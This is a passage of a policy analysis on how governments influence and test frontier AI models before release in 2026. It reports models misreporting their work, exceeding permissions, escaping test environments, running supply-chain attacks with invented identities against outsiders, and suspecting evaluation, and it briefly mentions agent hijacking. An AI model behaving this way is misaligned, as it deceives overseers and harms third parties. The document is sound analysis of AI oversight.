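Evidence of official influence is better for the next step. In late April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. Administration officials told the company they opposed this on security grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. One source added that some officials feared the extra users would leave too little computing power for the government's own work. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the objection. Anthropic declined to comment.

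On 2 June Anthropic did expand the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "several weeks of close collaboration" with the US government and others, but does not mention the April objection. Without the leaks, readers would have had no reason to think officials had opposed an earlier plan.

Anthropic planned to add 70 organisations, officials objected, and the company apparently did not go ahead for nearly five weeks. If the organisations would otherwise have joined at the start of May, the objection delayed them by about a month. Officials did not keep the numbers down for long, since the June expansion was twice the size of the one they had opposed. They may have influenced the security requirements for new members, but Anthropic did not say where those requirements came from.

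The shortage of computers complicates this. If Anthropic could not in fact have served 120 organisations in May, the plan would have stalled even without the objection, so by the counterfactual test officials restrained nothing. But the objection would have stopped the plan by itself, so by the same test the shortage made no difference either. The test rules out both causes because each would have been sufficient alone, yet something clearly held the release back. In that case, it would be fairer to say that the objection was enough to stop the plan but was not needed, and the same objection might well delay a company with enough computers. However, Anthropic presumably thought it could serve the extra users when it proposed adding them.

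The test also doesn't account for motive. If officials objected mainly to protect their own use of Mythos, the delay still counts as official restraint, but it is little evidence of whether access protects the public. Officials did have their own interest in the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing the use of Mythos Preview within the federal government while the administration was trying to blacklist its maker.

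The security worry had some basis too. Lowenkron and Anderson report that unauthorised users in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But the organisations waiting for access would have used the model to repair software. By 2 June the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, so a month's delay may have left other flaws unrepaired for longer.

### The two Astra models

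OpenAI limited the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September. In August it had said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. It confirmed that rating on 1 September and said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began the wider rollout, with a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

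UK AISI tested this model before release, so officials had some knowledge of it, but what they asked for, if anything, is not publicly known. The Critical rating alone could explain the limits. In June OpenAI openly attributed a delay to a government request. It gave a different explanation in September, which suggests that it received no similar request, but this is weak evidence because a company may follow a suggestion without announcing it. If an earlier draft of the launch plan surfaced with wider access to the cyber features, it would considerably strengthen the case that officials influenced the limits.

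Later that month OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave details in a Wall Street Journal interview. According to a Greek account of the interview, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services where this might be unsafe.

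OpenAI had good reasons to look careful the week it cancelled its model launch, including pressure from officials. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) recounts that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was seeking an injunction to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI had also just apologised for a June intrusion into Australian government websites, and its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a lunch with President Trump.

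Still, OpenAI's own explanation is fairly convincing. Jain compared the model with one already on sale and named specific faults. A company looking for a flattering excuse would hardly say that its new model was more likely to mislead customers. The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has previously shown new models. However, OpenAI gave up less by shelving an upgrade than it would have by withdrawing a product, because customers could go on using GPT-6.

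No official is known to have asked OpenAI to drop the model. The pressure may have led the company to set a higher bar than it would have a year earlier. But an injunction is a court order, so if Uthmeier's lawsuit changed the decision, the cause was the threat of binding law, and government access to the company had little to do with it.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays that are easy to confuse. A six-week delay applies to the training of the company's next model, whose initial stage Anthropic moved from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly applied that delay to the release of the latest model.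 Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly separates the training delay from a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it tested the model further.

The pause in releases is the clearest candidate for official restraint, though the training delay will presumably push back a later release as well. Amodei attributed the pause to the classifiers meant to block misuse, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He said no security incident or specific concern caused the training delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used the time to better protect its model weights and to move staff to safety work, including a new group of more than 100.

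Officials may have known about the unreleased models, because Anthropic had promised in June to show them such models earlier. But Amodei did not mention any request from officials, and the evaluators he said were working inside the company (METR, SecureBio and Accenture) are private organisations.

Amodei had other reasons to announce a delay. The essay that accompanied the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that would let regulators block a release, and it presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards following that legislation. A company that asks for such a law has an interest in showing that a developer can operate under it. Amodei also hoped that rivals would copy the measures.

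Investors may have mattered too. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The rise may reflect other news, but it still makes the announcement harder to treat as a pure commercial sacrifice.

Johnson notes that voters had turned against AI in the midterm elections earlier that month, and that the leader of the House Democrats, whose party won a majority, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. If Anthropic slowed down partly because it expected a new law, government did influence the release, but again mainly through the prospect of a binding rule. The public evidence points to the company's own caution, mixed with a campaign for legislation, much more than to a private request from the government.

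### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The dates of officials' requests would rule out some explanations, since a request cannot cause a decision that the company has already made. For GPT-6.1, the useful documents would be the test results, the minutes of the meeting that shelved the model and any messages from officials. A message sent before the decision might have caused it, but the company could already have been about to decide the same thing.

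A release plan made before contact with the government is better evidence because it records what the company intended. Of these cases, only Mythos Preview has both a reported plan and a reported objection to it, and that plan is known only from unnamed sources. Such a plan can also hide official influence, because a company in constant touch with the government may leave out anything it expects officials to dislike.

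It also helps to compare launches of the same model in countries whose governments have different powers. Because the developer and the underlying model are the same, a later date or a missing feature in one country may be due to its laws or officials. Delayed launches in Europe allow this comparison, although companies also delay for commercial reasons. The method fails when one government's demand changes the release everywhere, as happened with Fable 5.

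Researchers could also compare similar developers with and without access, provided they allow for one being more cautious from the start. Suppose that company A gives officials access in June and company B does not. A's share of delayed risky releases rises from 20 to 60 per cent, while B's rises from 10 to 30 per cent. A's increase is 40 percentage points, but B's suggests that 20 of these would have come anyway, so the estimated effect of access is

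(60 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 20 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the two companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful for 2026, when some developers had much worse incidents than others. There are also so few developers and major releases that one unusual model could decide the result. All the leading American developers now have testing agreements, which leaves hardly any similar companies to compare them with.

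### Caution that leaves no request behind

A researcher who counts only documented requests will make the opposite error. Of these four cases, they would count only the April objection to widening access to Mythos Preview, and would treat the other three as evidence that officials did nothing. But OpenAI knew from the GPT-5.6 review that officials worried about cyber capabilities, and it might have restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber features partly to avoid another such review. In that case, officials would have influenced the release without making a request.

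If a company becomes more careful in CAISI's main areas (cyber, biological and chemical risks) than in others, that suggests official influence. The limits on GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern, and Anthropic's improvements to its misuse classifiers may too. GPT-6.1's dishonesty fits less well, so OpenAI's own standards more likely explain why it shelved that model. The model's tendency to exceed its permissions is harder to classify, because by September governments had seen OpenAI's agents break into real systems and had begun to care about such behavior.

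The timing of safety work can also help. If a developer strengthens its cyber safeguards soon after learning that officials will test them, and before its own tests find a new problem, it is probably preparing for the officials. If the work begins after an alarming internal result, the company might have done it anyway. Internal engineering records would usually show whether the work or the result came first, but companies seldom publish them, and a government that receives only the finished model would not see them either.

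## What officials see before a release

How well officials can judge a model depends partly on what the developer lets them examine. In pre-release testing, an outside body evaluates a model or its safeguards before the public can use it. The testers may get a few days with a finished product or several weeks with a version that refuses no requests. When testing is voluntary, the developer largely decides which they get.

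### How a test works

Before a test, the developer tells officials that a model is coming and roughly when, so that they can free up staff and computers. It then chooses which version to share. A model goes through many versions in training, and the developer may keep adjusting it until shortly before launch. An early version may therefore be weaker than the one the public receives. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves little time for changes. Testing an early version thoroughly and repeating the most important tests on the final one would solve both problems, but it would require more work from both sides.

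Testers need the safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and on to measure how hard it is to make the model do it. If a model can complete eight of ten hacking exercises but its safeguards block all ten, a tester who receives only the guarded version will record a score of zero, the same as for a model with no hacking skill. Only the first model could complete the exercises once somebody found a jailbreak. Developers can switch off classifiers, but they can't switch off refusal training, so they have to supply another version of the model that never had it.

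Documents help testers decide where to look, especially the developer's own test results and a description of how the safeguards work. OpenAI was open with UK AISI about the GPT-5.6 safeguards, which must have saved the testers a lot of guesswork.

Repairs use up much of the available time. If testers attack the safeguards for three days and the developer then needs four days to fix what they found, 30 days is enough for four rounds. One week is enough for one, which leaves no time to check whether the repairs worked.

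The developer normally hears the results first, since it has to make the repairs, and the public may not hear them at all. UK AISI's findings often appear in developers' system cards, but CAISI's seldom do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some. In an earlier collaboration, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI credited NIST with work that led to the discovery of two new vulnerabilities.

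CAISI still publishes some assessments. NIST lists reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, Chinese models from the summer of 2026, although by then, according to Transformer, the administration had told the centre to stop issuing its model assessments. The public can therefore read the US government's assessments of some Chinese models that anyone can download, but not of the unreleased American models that only officials and the developer have seen.

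### From the Bletchley pledges to the current agreements

The first promises were general. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release. Levi and colleagues regard these commitments as the forerunner of the current American approach. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. Neither pledge was legally binding, and the Bletchley statement did not settle practical matters such as how long before release testers would get a model.

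In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each made a more specific agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. They published their findings, with the AI Security Institute posting the o1 results on 18 December 2024. Outsiders knew more about the results of official testing in 2024 than they do now.

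The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere in 2025, and all three include a commitment to work with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A separate partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications, according to AISI. One subject of that partnership is how to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

Google, Microsoft and xAI reached testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had carried out about 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the US government GPT-5.5 before launch. Jurnalul also reported that US officials had not said which models they had tested or what the new agreements changed.

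Microsoft was somewhat more forthcoming. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it described a programme of joint research with both governments alongside national security evaluations, and argued that one-off testing would not be enough. But Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website the same month without explanation. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether these agreements promise as much as those of 2024.

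The federal "super intelligence" centre described in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) is CAISI under its new name, not a second testing body. The renaming should not affect the testing agreements, because the order behind it does not require agencies to alter existing contracts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *What's In A Name* (2026).

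### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 was meant to turn these separate arrangements into a regular procedure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to do two things.

The order required officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have crossed it. Officials also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them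 to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early. The order requires protection for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

The threshold depends only on cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI's own testing covers more than cyber capability, but CAISI has a small role in the order. NIST's director is among those consulted about the scheme's design, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA director must consult before designating a model.

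The order also does not specify most of what makes a test informative, including which version of the model officials should receive, whether they can have it without safeguards, and what should happen if they find something alarming. A developer could give officials a fully safeguarded model for three days and still comply. Because the benchmarking is classified, Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider which staff would need security clearances. The classification may also limit how many of a developer's engineers can learn the details of what officials found.

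Some of the terms resulted from bargaining. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the signed version added the commerce secretary to the list of officials consulted.

### When the 30 days begin

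Accounts of the order differ on when the government gets its 30 days of early access. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places this period before models are "released more broadly", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before public release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, places the period before release to trusted partners.

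Taft is right. The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Under the order's wording, officials could start testing the model on 30 January, while only the developer had it. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, officials would start on 2 March, a day after the selected companies got the model, and any advice about who should get it first would come too late.

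The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and the public's, so a developer could release the model to everyone a week after the partners received it or keep it restricted for a year. The order also does not specify how to count the 30 days if a developer skips the partner stage, though counting back from the first release to anyone outside the company would be natural. The 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

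### The framework that nobody outside has read

Officials had until 1 August to finish the framework. Three days before that deadline, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that it was still unclear how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, it did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework.

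It is not entirely clear how much even the largest developers knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios reporting relayed by the Croatian site tportal in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Both reports can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, these companies may have learned little from the briefing.

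A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily publish the framework, even though it was unclassified. Only developers and researchers who needed them would receive the criteria for which models it covers and the method for measuring those models' cyber skills.

In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the large companies had read the rules, while officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the document was still unpublished and the standards confidential. The government had no duty to publish results or name the companies taking part. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials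 to move to White House* added only that CAISI plays a role in the framework. No public copy is known to have appeared by early December.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed hacking benchmark might be useful to attackers. But neither reason applies to basic procedural details, such as how long a review lasts, which agency receives the findings and whether a developer can reply to them. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a launched model passed a government review, failed one or never had one. Smaller developers invited to join face a related problem because, as Semafor noted, companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms.

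### Washington before London

The White House also asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September 2026. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Neither company replied to Kelly's questions.

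A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy did not previously exclude the British, since UK AISI tested both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before their public launches. It may only have meant that the Americans tested first, but in September the models went on sale before the British had their turn. Kelly adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

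UK AISI can still test these models after launch, as any customer can, but it may have to get past the safeguards without the special access it had to GPT-5.6. Any weakness it finds will already be in a product people are using, whereas its reports on GPT-5.6 led to repairs before launch. The American request has probably made pre-release testing weaker overall, unless CAISI looks just as hard for the same kinds of weakness. Outsiders can't tell whether it does, because its results are unpublished.

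Both companies apparently complied with the informal request, so officials seem to have leverage over what developers do before a release. In this case, however, they used it to reduce scrutiny by an ally rather than to change the models. The two institutes had worked closely that summer on a joint assessment of the cyber skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but they did not need an American developer to share an unreleased model for that.

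European officials can also lose access, as the EU agency ENISA did with Mythos in June. The European Commission has a stronger legal position than UK AISI because the AI Act lets it request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. This power may not have helped much with Mythos, because the Act covers models on the European market and it is debatable whether a preview for selected organisations counts. A developer might also receive a European request to share a model while under an American order not to share it.

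### Late access and late notice

A developer can also let testers in too late without a government asking it to. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published the model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, only some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had been among the model's outside testers.

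The argument was partly about dates. People outside Google could already use the model in March, and UK AISI appears to have received it only after that launch. By the definition used here, the public could therefore use the model before the institute had tested it. One could argue in Google's defense that an experimental version is still part of testing and that the full release came later, but that distinction would make little difference to someone planning to misuse the model.

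Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risk, if at all. The commitments set no deadline for giving a government access to a model, which makes it harder to say that Google broke a promise. Google's slowness in explaining who had tested Gemini is therefore a better ground for complaint than the timing of the test.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was late in notifying the Australian government. The late information was about an event rather than a model. Until officials knew of the intrusion, they could not check what the agent had reached or close the gap it had used.

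Even an excellent testing agreement might not have prevented this delay. Such an agreement lets officials examine a model but may not require the developer to report what its models have done elsewhere. A model may also enter the systems of a government other than the one that tested it. Under Representative Lieu's bill, the incident report would go to the US Department of Homeland Security, so Australia would still have depended on OpenAI or the US government to tell it.

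### Harm before the test begins

The Medicare intrusion also shows why testing a model at its public launch can be too late. Models in internal use often have fewer safeguards than the public version and have access to the company's own computers. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models got out of the environments meant to contain them.

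Access under the June order starts before the public launch, but perhaps still not early enough. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, before the order existed. If the order had applied and Anthropic had allowed the full 30 days, officials would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff began using it widely and even longer after training began.

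If a company never releases a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the 30 days never start. Yet a model that oversteps its permissions can do damage inside the company even if it is never released. The order lets developers approach the government about models still in development, but does not require them to.

Earlier access also carries risks for the testers. In August UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. The agents ran on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its testing procedures because of the incident. A government will learn more from unfinished models without safeguards, but it also needs to be able to contain them.

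American officials have begun to pay attention to this stage. NIST's list of publications includes CAISI's practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. The White House accord of September calls for companies to monitor their models during training as well as after deployment. After a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatories committed to having minimum standards for these internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

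Under the accord, however, the people who look at a model during training are mainly the company's own staff and an auditor it hires. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can skip their evaluations. Officials would learn of a problem during training only if the company chose to tell them or if the problem had already affected someone outside the company.

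## Judging a model without the developer's expertise

Officials who receive an unreleased model in good time still need three kinds of knowledge to judge it. Testers must know how to build a realistic target, draw out the model's full abilities and keep it contained. Somebody then has to work out what the result implies outside the test. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle because it depends on what the release is worth and who would suffer the harm.

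Skilled testers can still misread their results. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

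Testers may also leave the decision about acceptable risk to others. UK AISI's survey of two years of testing was not meant to make policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch after an internal advisory group made a recommendation.

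### Who has the knowledge and who has the power

CAISI, the government's testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but its testers had little to do with the order. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier and that its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but that this work hardly affected the outcome. Politico named the Treasury and commerce secretaries, the national cyber director, the official in charge of export controls and three White House aides as taking part in the discussions. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the government had already acted on the disputed jailbreak evidence.

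In Britain the testers are closer to the top of government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). British ministers can therefore get a technical opinion quickly, but they can't order a developer to hold back a model. American officials found a power to give such an order and used it with little help from their own specialists.

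Ordinary briefings don't make up for this. IFP, an American think tank, says briefings to policymakers are infrequent, high-level and "sanitized" because too few people in government have the expertise to give better ones. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could bring technical advice closer to decision-makers, though critics fear the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings.

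### What British testers found in 2026

UK AISI publishes enough to show what a government tester can do. In April it tested GPT-5.5 on a suite of 95 narrow hacking tasks. The model passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Today reports that it took under 11 minutes to solve one task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

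The institute then spent five months building a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

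This testing is impressive, but it is much harder to tell what the results mean for a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats UK AISI gave. The models had no cyber safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. However, UK AISI thought larger budgets or a human helper could improve the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

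The September findings on GPT-6 Astra concerned what the model does without being asked. UK AISI gave it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would attack outsiders to solve them. It sometimes did, by slipping malicious code into open-source software that others rely on (a supply-chain attack). It also invented identities to deceive the software's developers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

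OpenAI got the opposite result in its own tests. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, against 73 by Sol. It concluded that Astra, the newer model, was better aligned, meaning more likely to keep to what its users want. Both results may be correct, since a model can behave better in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hacking exercise. An official who saw only one of the results would get the wrong impression.

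It is also unclear how closely the simulation resembled reality. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded this, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. But UK AISI pointed out that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies attacked after wrongly deciding that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

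### When the results arrived

UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Only selected organisations had the model at that point, so the findings could still inform a decision about general release.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the launch, and OpenAI included early results in the system card of 3 September, the day the rollout began. They showed 60 attacks in 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled it out more clearly. The card's section on UK AISI's tests had no figures for earlier models. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol and the higher rate of 29.2 per cent came out on 28 September, when customers had already had access for up to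 25 days. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the launch, so OpenAI probably had to make its decision using incomplete results.

The Zero Energy results came later still, on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on public sale two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards than the tested version, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian account of a Guardian story. OpenAI may have seen the results before the public did. But GPT-6 Astra had been out for nearly three months, so the public evidence came too late to affect its launch.

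Testers can also miss a danger because they don't know to look for it. UK AISI designed its supply-chain test after models had carried out such attacks on real software, and it called detecting entirely new failures an urgent and open question. Such a failure had already occurred in its own cyber evaluation of 28 July, when agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Other harms may lie outside a tester's main concerns. In May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief.

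### How often a warning would be right

Even good testers will raise many false alarms if most releases are safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers make 20 releases and 2 of them are dangerous. The testers flag 80 per cent of the dangerous releases and 20 per cent of the safe ones. On average they flag 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 dangerous releases and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 safe ones, so only about 31 per cent of the flagged releases (1.6 of 5.2) are dangerous.

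Better testers improve these figures, but it matters how they are better.

| Dangerous releases flagged | Safe releases flagged | Average number of flags | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous releases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5.2 | 31% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 20% | 5.5 | 35% | 0.1 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 64% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 5% | 2.8 | 68% | 0.1 |

Raising fewer false alarms doubles the credibility of a warning without catching any more dangerous models, whereas catching more of them greatly reduces the number missed but hardly makes a warning more credible. A government that wants ministers to take its testers seriously therefore has reason to spend money on checking doubtful results. If the original testers repeated the test on every flagged model and acted only on those that failed twice, 64 per cent of the remaining flags would be right, but the testers would miss 0.72 dangerous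 releases on average instead of 0.4. This assumes that the errors in the two tests are independent, which they would not be if both tests used the same unrealistic simulation.

A 31 per cent chance of danger may still be enough to justify a delay. If delaying a release costs C and delaying a dangerous one prevents harm worth H, then delaying every flagged release is worthwhile when 1.6 × H > 5.2 × C, which means H must be more than 3.25 times C. A model that could help someone attack a power grid seems to meet this condition easily, provided that a few weeks' delay would prevent the attack. The testers can estimate the 31 per cent, but they have no special authority on the values of H and C.

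Nobody knows the real error rates for frontier models. To measure them, we would need to know which past releases were dangerous, and the absence of a disaster so far doesn't prove that a release was safe.

### Hiring and borrowing experts

The most direct way for a government to judge models better is to hire people who know more. UK AISI has done this with some success, and many of its roughly 100 staff came from technology companies and the intelligence agencies. Besides its annual budget of £66 million, it received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year has not grown since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 funds at about $15 million by counting half of a two-year government loan. It also reports that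 UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people at most.

Money is only part of the difficulty in hiring people who can test these models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that they could easily earn more in the private sector, and he wants to bring them into government for limited "tours of duty". A bill before the House would give CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. According to NIST, CAISI also requires US citizenship, which excludes many people in a field that recruits worldwide. The safety group that Anthropic formed in November is about as large as all of UK AISI.

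Governments can also borrow experts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a task force that brings in specialists from the defence, energy and health agencies, among others, who know about weapons or pathogens even if they have never trained a model. UK AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design.

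Experts hired by the developer are less independent, and the developer controls what they see. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. It found little misbehaviour in most of its tests. But at one of the highest reasoning settings, over 40 per cent of samples included a remark that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. An official who read only the rates would have missed this, so a government that relies on outside experts still needs someone who can understand the caveats in their findings.

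### Delegation and judging the people

A regulator can also let the firm carry out the checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it, but for decades the manufacturer's own employees have done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

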